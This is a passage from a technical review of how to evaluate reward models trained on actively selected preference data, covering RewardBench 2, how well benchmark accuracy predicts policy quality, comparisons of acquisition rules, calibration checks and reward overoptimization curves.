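A benchmark is a fixed public test whose cases come from outside the selection loop. The acquisition rule therefore cannot distort them the way it distorts a test set held out from actively selected data. But every benchmark has its own target distribution, which may differ from the comparisons a developer cares about. A high score also does not guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy. Studies that compare acquisition rules disagree about whether active selection beats random choice.

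### How RewardBench 2 works

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70 per cent are previously unreleased prompts that people had typed into chatbots. In five of the domains, each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones. A reward model gets a point if it scores the correct one highest, so guessing would give 25 per cent. This is harder than judging pairs. If a reward model ranked the correct response above each incorrect one 90 per cent of the time, and the three results were independent, it would pick the correct response only 73 per cent of the time.

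| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers established which responses are correct | Weight of one prompt (Focus = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 1.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 3.1 |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote among models' answers, then a manual check | 2.7 |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria and a manual check | 1.1 |
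| Focus | 495 | The incorrect responses answer a slightly different prompt | 1.0 |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote and checked the answers | 4.9 |

The Ties domain contains questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. For example, if the correct answers score between 1.6 and 2.0 and the best incorrect one scores 0.5, the gap is 1.1 and the spread is 0.4, so the model meets both criteria.

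The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so a Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. These weights can change which training data look better. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on two preference datasets. The best model trained on the Skywork data scored 66.7 overall, and the best one trained on the Tulu data scored 63.5. But the Tulu model scored higher on Factuality, 74.3 against 62.9. If Factuality counted for half the total and the other domains for a tenth each, the Tulu model would score higher overall, 67.8 against 65.2. An acquisition rule also changes the make-up of the training data, so its benchmark result depends on these weights too.

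Some of the incorrect responses are artificial too. For more than half of the Factuality prompts, the researchers told language models to insert subtle errors. Reward models detected these errors more easily than those that arose naturally.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models are biased towards text from the language model they started from. They compared how different reward models ranked eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Qwen and Tulu. The bias was small but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. The benchmark therefore uses responses from 20 models.

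If a study starts every reward model from the same language model, this bias affects all its acquisition rules alike. But the training data can add another bias. Reward models trained on the Tulu data, which include Tulu's own responses, favoured Tulu's text more than those trained on the Skywork data did. An acquisition rule that often picks responses from particular language models might have a similar effect, though no one seems to have tested this.

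### Does a higher score mean a better policy?

Benchmark accuracy predicts results better when the reward model only chooses among finished responses than when it is used to train a policy. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes in response to the scores and can move towards responses that the reward model scores incorrectly.

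Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared the two uses in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true measure of quality for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they divided the true improvement from using the imperfect reward model by the improvement from using the true one. The table shows how accuracy correlates with this ratio and with the measures of success in two other studies.

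| Study | Where accuracy was measured | Use of the reward model | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | RewardBench | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | RewardBench | Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* | Starting policy's responses | Reinforcement learning (RLOO) | −0.28 |
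| *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* | UltraFeedback responses | Reinforcement learning (RLOO) | −0.51 |

How well test prompts match actual use also matters. Wen and colleagues found that, in best-of-N sampling, a reward model's accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with results on maths. For accuracy on any other kind of prompt, the correlation with those results was at most 0.34. Under PPO, the correlation was only about 0.15 even for maths prompts.

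The negative correlations in the table come from six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be perfectly accurate but to give almost the same score to every likely response. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that such a model trains a policy slowly because its reward variance, the variance of its scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt, is low. The time to reach a given improvement is at least proportional to the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. Across the six models, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the training prompts, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. The paper warns that the sign of accuracy's correlation depends on which reward models are included, so the negative values do not mean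 that accuracy is generally harmful.

Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, and one that scored 6 on RewardBench 2 lowered the average to 38. But nine reward models with benchmark scores between 50 and 69 all produced policies that averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation within this group is about −0.25, indistinguishable from zero with nine points. Three reward models built on a different language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the highest benchmark scores, 69 to 73, but their policies averaged only 54.5 to 56.4. Malik and colleagues found a similar pattern with other benchmarks, and they advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

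### Gains from rules that seek wide gaps

Melikidze and colleagues trained a new reward model on each acquisition rule's comparisons and scored it on RewardBench 2. Separately, they trained a policy on the same comparisons with DPO, which needs no reward model, and averaged its results on four benchmarks. The table shows the results in percentage points for about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback.

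| Rule | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8 | 4.6 |
| InfoMax | 58.7 | 1.6 |
| DTS | 51.4 | 2.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | 52.0 | 1.6 |
| DRTS | 60.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 62.9 | 12.0 |
| MaxMin | 60.8 | 11.1 |
| DeltaQwen | 39.0 | 13.7 |

Melikidze and colleagues measured how much results varied by chance, then treated differences of at least 2 points on RewardBench 2 and 0.8 points on the policy benchmarks as significant. By this standard, DRTS and DeltaUCB, which select for wide quality gaps, beat random choice on both measures. DTS and MaxMinLCB, which select for strong responses, did worse than random choice on both. InfoMax, which selects for uncertain pairs, did worse on the policy benchmarks and fell just short of a significant gain on RewardBench 2. Even in this favourable study, most of the older active rules offered no advantage.

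The last two rows are not active rules. MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 responses to each prompt and keeps the best and worst, so it uses 15 times as many ratings as a rule that sends the judge two responses. DeltaQwen uses no labels and always treats a large Qwen model's response as better than a small one's. Its data produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model, so how well a dataset trains one may be a poor guide to how well it trains the other.

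Two benchmarks accounted for most of DRTS's policy gains over random choice. AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the responses, contributed 57 per cent of the gains, and TruthfulQA contributed 27 per cent. The gains also depended on the training method. Random choice did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, but only with large datasets.

For reward models, the savings in labels were modest. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat one trained on 60,000 random comparisons, but a reward model needed about 40,000 actively chosen comparisons to match the benchmark score of one trained on a full dataset chosen without active selection.

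The rules that use two ratings per prompt all produced reward models scoring between 51 and 63. Malik and colleagues, using the same starting model, found no relationship in this range between the benchmark score and the performance of the policy trained with PPO. DeltaUCB's 6-point lead over random choice might therefore help in best-of-N sampling but make little difference in reinforcement learning. This is an inference from two separate studies, because Melikidze and colleagues did not train policies with their reward models.

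### No consistent gain in online training

Oh and colleagues compared random selection with one active selection rule in online DPO, where the policy keeps generating new responses and learning from labels on them. They used four small language models, several judges and three random seeds per setting. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. For example, when GPT-5 labelled and judged the responses of Qwen2.5-7B, the policy trained on randomly selected pairs beat its starting model 54.7 per cent of the time, compared with 49.0 per cent for the policy trained on actively selected pairs.

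The active rule also took about 20 times as long per cycle of selection and training, 181 seconds instead of 9. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the price of labels. If the processor costs $3 an hour, the extra time costs about 14 cents per cycle, which would be expensive next to a cheap machine-generated label but could be worthwhile if it saved a doctor's time.

The experiments provide weak evidence that active selection makes training more stable. In some settings, it seemed to prevent a collapse in the policy's general abilities. When Gemma-2B was trained to avoid harmful answers using labels from the Beaver reward model, its accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection (standard deviation 15.9) and did not change with active selection. But each average covers only three seeds, and one run losing 28 points while two were unaffected would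 produce about the same mean and standard deviation as random selection did. Accuracy also collapsed with active selection in other settings. With Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback and labels from a DeBERTa reward model, it fell by an average of 9.4 points with active selection and rose by 1.1 with random selection.

### A large gain with several causes

Asghari and colleagues report a much larger benefit. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their exploration algorithm matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels. But the offline version used only responses from the starting policy, while the exploration algorithm kept updating the policy and sampling new responses from it. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore combines the effects of online learning and active selection.

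The online version from Asghari and colleagues is a better baseline for selection. It also draws 16 responses from the current policy, but sends a random pair for labelling. They conclude that online learning and exploration each bring large gains. They also predict a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but only by extending fitted curves well beyond the 200,000 training prompts.

The same simulated labeller provided the training labels and judged the final policies, so the test would not show whether the algorithm had learned the labeller's errors.

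### Why the results might differ

The three studies differ in too many ways to attribute their disagreement to any one of them.

| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate responses | From 30 language models | From the current policy | From the current policy |
| Size of trained model | 8 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion | 9 billion |
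| Active rule | Several, including wide-gap rules | Unpredictable prompts, then wide-gap pairs | Pairs on which an ensemble disagrees |
| Source of the rule's predictions | Ensemble of reward models | The policy itself | Ensemble of reward models |
| Labeller | Language-model judge | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Main test | Public benchmarks | Win rate according to a judge | Win rate according to the labeller |

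Seeking wide gaps cannot be the whole explanation, because both Oh and Melikidze tested rules that do so. The pool of responses may matter more. Responses from thirty language models of very different quality have much wider gaps than repeated samples from one small policy. Yet Asghari and colleagues also sampled from one policy and found a benefit. They used an ensemble to measure uncertainty, whereas Oh and colleagues used the policy's own probabilities, which could be a poor guide to what it still needs to learn. Oh's rule was also the only one that could change the mix of prompts.

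Testing these explanations would require changing one factor at a time, for instance by running DeltaUCB on responses from a single policy. Of the three groups, only Melikidze and colleagues measured the resulting reward models' accuracy on a benchmark. Oh and colleagues trained no reward models, so their results bear more on active selection for policies than on the quality of actively trained reward models.

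### Biases from filtering and picking winners

Benchmark designers often use existing models to filter test items, which can favour or disadvantage those models. Suppose reward models A and B are both right on 80 per cent of 10,000 comparisons, and their errors are independent. To make the test harder, the designer keeps all 2,000 comparisons that A gets wrong and half of the 8,000 it gets right. A's accuracy falls to 4,000 out of 6,000, or 67 per cent, while B's stays at 80 per cent. A copy of A retrained with a different random seed would probably also score higher than A, because it would not repeat all of A's errors. If A was the baseline trained on randomly selected comparisons, an active selection rule would therefore probably seem to help even if it was no better than random selection.

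Keeping only the items that a model gets right has the opposite effect. For its Factuality domain, RewardBench 2 used GPT-4o to label responses as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and RewardBench 2 discarded the roughly 30 per cent of items on which the two models disagreed. This should favour both models and any reward model that shares their judgments. The advantage may be small, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.3 per cent on the finished domain, where the best score was 87.2.

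Picking the best-scoring of several selection rules also exaggerates that rule's measured performance, because of the winner's curse described earlier. If ten equally good rules produce reward models with a true accuracy of 80 per cent and independent errors, the best score on 2,000 items would average about 81.4 per cent.

RewardBench 2's unequal weighting of prompts raises the standard error from 1.1 points to about 1.4 for a reward model that is right 60 per cent of the time in every domain. Melikidze and colleagues compared nine rules. If all nine were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 2 points too high, which is too small to explain DeltaUCB's 6-point lead over random choice. But active rules, unlike random choice, usually have settings to tune. If a developer uses benchmark scores to choose them, each setting tried is another chance for a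 lucky result.

### Leaderboards that choose their own comparisons

Some evaluations use active selection themselves. Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how it turned about 240,000 votes into a ranking. It did not choose the pairs of models uniformly. The probability of showing pair a was proportional to the expected reduction in the width of its confidence interval:

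√(Vₐ/nₐ) − √(Vₐ/(nₐ + 1))

Here nₐ is the number of votes on the pair so far, and Vₐ is the estimated variance of its weighted results. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear next as one with 400.

To correct for this, Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's contribution to the Bradley–Terry loss by the pair's selection probability. The ranking then represents a population in which every pair of language models is equally common. Their confidence intervals for the win rates, which use a normal approximation, require every selection probability to stay above a minimum and converge to a fixed value. This is similar to the stability condition for other adaptive data.

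The paper checks the intervals for its Bradley–Terry scores by simulating votes from known scores, with 20 trials per setting. Coverage was close to the target regardless of the number of language models. However, the paper does not state that the simulated votes followed the active sampling rule, so the check may not have tested the effect of adaptive selection. With only 20 trials, the measured coverage of a 95 per cent interval for any one language model's score would also have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

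The benefit of active sampling depended on what the researchers wanted to estimate. In another simulation, random sampling needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates between pairs to a given precision, 54 per cent more than the 4,400 the active rule needed. It needed only 5 per cent more votes to estimate the Bradley–Terry scores.

Developers who test reward models on Arena votes have to consider how the website chose the pairs. Chiang and colleagues explain that the votes they collected were concentrated on pairs of language models of similar quality. These votes therefore probably include more near-ties than votes on a uniform mix of pairs would, which lowers a reward model's unweighted accuracy.

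This may affect existing benchmarks, such as the human preference test in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which uses votes from Chatbot Arena. Nine reward models that Malik and colleagues trained scored between 59.5 and 63.5 per cent on that test, but between 76 and 86 per cent on the original RewardBench. Close matches could explain part of the difference, but so could ordinary disagreement between people. When experts relabelled a sample of Arena votes, they agreed with the original voters 73 to 83 per cent of the time.

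The voters' prompts may also differ from those of other users, since Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Weighting the pairs of language models equally would not correct for such a difference.

### Designing a fair comparison

To test whether active selection helps, a developer should compare each active rule with random selection from the same pool of prompts and responses, using the same starting model, labeller and training method. If the active version also learns online, the random version should too, as in the study by Asghari and colleagues.

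Every rule should have the same label budget, including any labels used to start the selection loop or tune its settings. The developer should count individual ratings, because a rule like MaxMin can use 30 ratings to produce one comparison for a prompt. The developer should also record computing time separately, so that others can judge whether the saving in labels justifies it.

The whole loop should run several times with different random seeds, since a small early difference can change which comparisons the rule selects later. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, this variation alone gives the difference in mean accuracy between two rules a standard error of 0.8 points with three independent runs per rule. Ten runs per rule would reduce it to 0.45 points, but more test labels would not reduce it.

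All the resulting reward models should then be tested on the same audit set, sampled at random from a stated target distribution and hidden from every selection loop. As in the earlier examples, detecting a difference of a point or two can take well over a thousand labels. These labels should come from the people whose preferences matter, or at least from a judge not used for training.

The developer should choose the settings and the best selection rule using random comparisons kept separate from the audit set, then use the audit set once to compare that rule with random selection. Public benchmarks can supplement this test by showing how the reward models perform in particular domains. If the developer plans to use the reward model to train a policy, they should also train a policy with each reward model and ask people to compare the policies' responses.

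## How should calibration be checked?

A reward model's scores imply how likely people are to prefer one response to another, and a calibration check compares these probabilities with what people choose. Calibration matters whenever a developer uses the size of a score difference, for example in an acquisition rule that selects pairs with probabilities near 0.5. If active selection uses only the tested model's probabilities, the developer can still check each probability fairly, but the average error will be wrong. If it uses other information, the checks of individual probabilities can be wrong too.

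### Measures of calibration

For each pair, the reward model gives the response it scores higher a probability between 0.5 and 1 of being preferred. The developer groups pairs with similar probabilities into bins and calculates how often labellers prefer the higher-scored response in each bin. A reliability curve plots this frequency against the average predicted probability in each bin. The curve follows the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated and falls below it if the model is overconfident.

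The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the curve in one number:

ECE = Σ (share of pairs in bin) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

Using the probability given to the winner, rather than the probability given to the higher-scored response, would be a mistake. The winner wins by definition, so the observed frequency would be 100 per cent in every bin. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that only a model that was always certain and always right could then have zero error. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, avoids the problem by counting every pair twice, once in each order.

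The Brier score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the labeller prefers the response and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Unlike the ECE, it also improves when a model distinguishes clear pairs from close ones.

Suppose a reward model assigns a probability of 0.55 to 20 per cent of the pairs in the target distribution and 0.95 to the other 80 per cent. Its predictions are correct for 55 per cent of the first group and 85 per cent of the second. The ECE is then 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, and the Brier score is 0.160. A model that assigned 0.79, the overall frequency of correct predictions, to every pair would have an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score of 0.166. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) bases its comparisons on the Brier score and a similar measure.

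ECE and the Brier score can also disagree in practice. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of calibrating an AI judge built on the language model Gemma-2-9B. Temperature scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of every prediction by the same constant, gave an ECE of 0.083 and a Brier score of 0.122. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score gave a slightly worse ECE, 0.088, but a much better Brier score, 0.095.

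### Why a majority label is not enough

Preference probabilities describe the share of people who prefer a response, so the labels used to check calibration have to come from individuals. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer response A, and the reward model correctly gives it a probability of 0.7. If one randomly chosen person labels each such comparison, A will win 70 per cent of them. If three people vote and the developer records only the majority, A will win 78 per cent. With a very large panel, A would win almost every time, and the correct model would look badly underconfident.

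Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed this on a dataset in which 100 people judged how the meanings of each pair of sentences were related. An oracle whose predictions were the exact vote shares had an ECE of 0.25 against the majority label, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model. Temperature scaling lowered the trained model's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The dataset consists of pairs on which an earlier panel of five had disagreed, so the effect is probably larger than on typical pairs. An acquisition rule that seeks near-ties would produce a test set with similar disagreement.

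The term "miscalibration" does not always refer to probabilities. Bharadwaj and colleagues use it for how often models disagree with the human majority, which is a measure of accuracy.

One label per pair is enough for a reliability curve, because each bin averages over many pairs. But if a bin contains some pairs on which 90 per cent of people agree with the model and others on which 70 per cent do, the curve shows only the average. These differences within a bin determine whether selection can change the curve.

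### When selection uses only the stated probability

Consider all the pairs to which the model gives the same probability. Let s be a pair's selection probability and π the share of people who prefer the higher-scored response. In a large sample of selected pairs, the frequency will be close to

observed frequency = average of π + Cov(s, π) / average of s

with the averages and the covariance taken over all pairs with that stated probability. If selection depends only on the stated probability, s is the same for all of them. The covariance is then zero, and the point on the reliability curve is correct.

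Selection still changes how many pairs fall in each bin. The table shows the effect in the example if the rule favours pairs near 0.5.

| Test set | Pairs at 0.55 | Pairs at 0.95 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 20% | 80% | 0.08 | 0.160 |
| Selected comparisons | 70% | 30% | 0.03 | 0.215 |

The same model looks better calibrated on the selected comparisons by ECE but worse by Brier score. Its ECE falls because it happens to be exact at 0.55. Its Brier score rises because the outcomes of close pairs are hard to predict, even when the model's probabilities are correct.

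The developer can correct the ECE without weighting individual labels. Scoring the whole unlabelled pool with the reward model gives the share of pairs in each bin, and the labels give the error in each bin. In this example, combining them recovers the pool's ECE of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. The method fails if a bin has no labels, which could easily happen if the selection rule always takes the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5.

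Some studies give each bin equal weight, including *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), which tested an AI judge on 490 pairs. The judge's average error was 0.12 when it stated a probability in words and 0.27 when the researchers took the probability from its token probabilities. An equally weighted average would be 0.05 for both test sets in the table, so selection of this kind cannot distort it. However, it counts a rare bin as much as a common one, so it does not measure the average error on the target distribution.

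### When selection uses other information

Now suppose the rule also uses ensemble disagreement. A quarter of the pairs at 0.95 are disputed, meaning that some ensemble members give much lower probabilities than others. The model's predictions are right for 70 per cent of the disputed pairs and 90 per cent of the rest, so the true figure for the whole group is 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 90, or 85 per cent. If the rule selects only disputed pairs, the test measures 70 per cent, and the model looks overconfident by 25 points instead of 10. Correcting the bin shares would not remove this error.

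Information-gain and experimental design rules can have the same effect, because they also distinguish between pairs with the same stated probability. So can any rule that favours particular topics. For example, Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Before calibration, answers it scored above 0.9 were right 94 per cent of the time on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but only 74 per cent of the time on a coding test. A selection rule that changed the proportion of coding prompts would therefore move the upper end of the curve, even if it did not use the judge's probabilities.

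The judge errors that Du and colleagues studied pose the same problem. If the errors cancel out only on the reference data, a judge calibrated on that data may not be calibrated on the selected comparisons.

When a reward model is retrained between rounds of selection, selection is unlikely to depend only on the final model's predicted probabilities, because the acquisition rule used earlier versions of the model. Suppose the final model gives 0.95 to two pairs that an earlier version had placed at 0.55 and 0.90. A rule that favours pairs near 0.5 would have been more likely to select the first. If people also disagree more about such pairs, the final model's calibration curve will be too low at 0.95, even though the rule never used ensemble disagreement.

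This affects the method in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025), which selects the images on which a classifier seems worst calibrated. It estimates the calibration error on an unlabelled image from labelled images with similar predicted probabilities, without importance weights. Omitting the weights is reasonable within one round, because the selection rule depends only on the current predictions. After retraining, though, the images chosen earlier may no longer be representative of images with the same prediction. The method achieved lower ECE than other selection rules on ordinary image test sets, but it has not been shown to give accurate calibration estimates for reward models.

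### Weighted bins and their precision

If the developer knows the selection probabilities, they can correct the calibration curve with importance weights wᵢ. In each bin, the observed frequency becomes Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if the labeller preferred the higher-scored response and 0 otherwise. The developer then averages the stated probabilities in the bin using the same weights.

Suppose disputed pairs were four times as likely to be selected as the others, and the developer has 350 labels at 0.95.

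| | Labels | Came true | Weight | Weighted labels | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 200 | 140 | 1 | 200 | 140 |
| Other | 150 | 135 | 4 | 600 | 540 |
| Total | 350 | 275 | | 800 | 680 |

The unweighted frequency is 275/350, or 79 per cent, and the weighted frequency is 680/800, or 85 per cent. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 246, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. This simple interval may be unreliable if earlier labels influenced the selection.

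*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves that, under covariate shift, weighting labelled cases in this way gives the calibration loss for the target distribution. If the weights are unknown, the developer can estimate them with a classifier, as in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020).

Small samples also inflate the ECE, because random errors above and below the diagonal both add to it rather than cancelling out. With 400 labels spread evenly over ten bins between 0.5 and 1, even a perfectly calibrated reward model would average an ECE of about 0.05. The developer can check whether a measured ECE is larger than chance would produce by repeatedly simulating labels from the model's own probabilities and calculating the ECE each time. The Brier score does not have this upward bias.

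A developer buying new labels can avoid weighting pairs within bins by freezing the model, choosing how many labels to buy for each bin, and drawing that bin's pairs at random. *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach for classifiers whose inner workings the tester cannot see. It starts with a weak assumption that each bin is calibrated, then updates it with the labels. For example, if the predictions are correct for 34 of 40 pairs in the 0.95 bin, the estimated frequency is 85.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 74 to 94 per cent. Repeated random draws from the estimated distributions for all the bins then give an interval for the ECE.

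Ji and colleagues let earlier results influence which bin to sample next. Fixing the number of labels per bin in advance is less flexible, but it avoids adaptivity bias in the bin averages.

### Recalibrating the probabilities

Recalibration adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing which response scores higher. In the example, temperature scaling fitted to labels from randomly selected pairs would lower 0.95 to 0.85 and 0.55 to 0.53, reducing the ECE from 0.08 to less than 0.01. If the labels at 0.95 all came from disputed pairs, the same method would lower 0.95 to about 0.70 and raise the ECE on the target distribution from 0.08 to about 0.13.

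*ActiveLab* (2023) recalibrates a classifier in every round of active learning, using the actively chosen labels. Recalibration improved several selection methods in the paper's experiments, so it is a plausible way to guide selection, but the probabilities may not be calibrated on the target distribution. The developer should recalibrate the final model with weighted labels or, more simply, with part of a random audit set. The rest of the audit set should be used only to check the result.

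Recalibration may need relatively few labels, because it fits only one or two parameters. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied a calibration fitted on maths answers to code, the expected calibration error was 0.142. Refitting with 100 labelled coding answers reduced it to 0.090. Much of the error remained, so a new calibration still needs testing.

### Separate curves for the policy's responses

Like accuracy, calibration has to be checked again on newly labelled pairs of responses from the current policy. These pairs need a separate curve, because pooling them with the old ones could hide errors. Suppose the reward model predicts an 80 per cent chance that people will prefer the higher-scored response, and they prefer it in 85 per cent of old pairs and 75 per cent of new ones. An equal mixture of the two would look perfectly calibrated.

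Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their judge on answers from four language models, then checked it on 25,600 maths answers that a different small language model wrote while training on the judge's scores. The judge's expected calibration error (ECE) on these answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the token probabilities of the same underlying model. Their judge was slightly underconfident throughout training, with an average score 4 to 6 percentage points below the small model's true accuracy.

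They then trained a policy only on problems that the starting model had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The judge was overconfident on these problems, giving an average probability of 0.28 when only 17 per cent of the answers were correct. Its ECE was 0.11. The problems had been selected by how often the model failed, not by the judge's stated probability, so there was no reason to expect the original calibration to hold. These results concern correct answers, not preferences, but a reward model could fail in the same way.

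### Measurements so far

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* seems to be the only study that compares the calibration of actively and randomly trained reward models. It trained small neural networks on 60 comparisons of simulated robot movements, using five methods of estimating uncertainty. It tested each method with three random seeds on held-out pairs from one walking task. The paper's method, which tracks uncertainty along a small set of directions in the network's parameter space, had the lowest ECE, and an actively trained ensemble had the lowest Brier score.

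This is weak evidence about active selection for language models. The labels were synthetic, and the dataset always listed the winner second. This order does not distort the ECE if it is calculated from the probability of the response the model favours, but it does if the ECE is calculated from the probability of the winner. In a separate test with labels from several people, no method predicted preferences well, and none did better with active selection than with random selection.

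*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found that reward models for text summaries were generally well calibrated, especially larger ones and those trained on more data. Active selection did not significantly improve their accuracy over random selection.

Other recent measurements cover either reward models trained without active selection or AI judges. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests whether a reward model can place responses in the right quality tier, and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) compares eight AI judges with human votes.

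| Study | What it tested | Test distribution | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardUQ* | Preference probabilities of reward models | RewardBench | Below 0.10 |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Quality tiers: bad, normal or good | RewardBench | 0.27 for the baseline, 0.05 for the best model |
| *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* | AI judges, after fitting to human votes | Chatbot comparisons, excluding ties | 0.03 to 0.10 |
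| Li and colleagues, *Judging with Confidence* | AI judges | 1,000 prompts, each with ten votes from Gemini playing different people | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | AI judge of correctness | The policy's own maths answers | 0.07, or 0.11 on hard problems |

These figures should not be read as a ranking, because the studies measured different things on different distributions. For instance, if ties are excluded, the probabilities apply only when a voter has a preference, and voters are most likely to have none on the near-ties that many acquisition rules select. A low ECE also may not indicate better training data. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, adding random errors to a reward model's training labels lowered its ECE on RewardBench, probably because noisy labels pull predictions towards 0.5 and so reduce overconfidence.

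## How should overoptimization be diagnosed?

Overoptimization means pushing a policy so far towards high reward model scores that its true quality levels off or falls. To diagnose it, a developer optimizes the policy by increasing amounts and has an independent judge assess the responses at each stage. Active selection could change the result, because the reward model's remaining errors may lie mostly in the kinds of responses that nobody labeled.

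### Proxy and gold curves

The standard diagnostic comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 comparisons in place of people. The researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models, then optimized a policy against each proxy. They plotted the average proxy and gold scores against the policy's distance from its starting point. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

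The distance is d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current policy's responses and the starting policy's. In best-of-n sampling, it depends only on the number of responses:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The fitted curves for the gain in gold score are

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β how quickly the proxy's errors erode them. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

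The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at n ≈ 1,400, with a gain of 1.25. The curve is so flat near the peak that any n from about 150 to 22,000 gives at least 96 per cent of that gain, so a developer who stops somewhat early loses little.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. Their gold model also supplied the training labels, so the gap between the proxy and gold reward curves does not measure any difference between those labels and what people want.

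They found no simple law for the amount of training data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by about √(2 ln m) standard deviations. M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses, and a KL limit of K lets the policy pick roughly the best of e^K, so the smaller of these two numbers limits the gain.

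Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57.1 per cent for M itself. But ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment does not establish the exact formula. If the gain were proportional to √(ln M), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 per cent.

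The theory assumes that pairs are chosen without any information about their rewards, so it doesn't cover most acquisition rules. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work, so a developer cannot yet use the formula to set a KL limit for actively selected data.

### Why the highest score is too high

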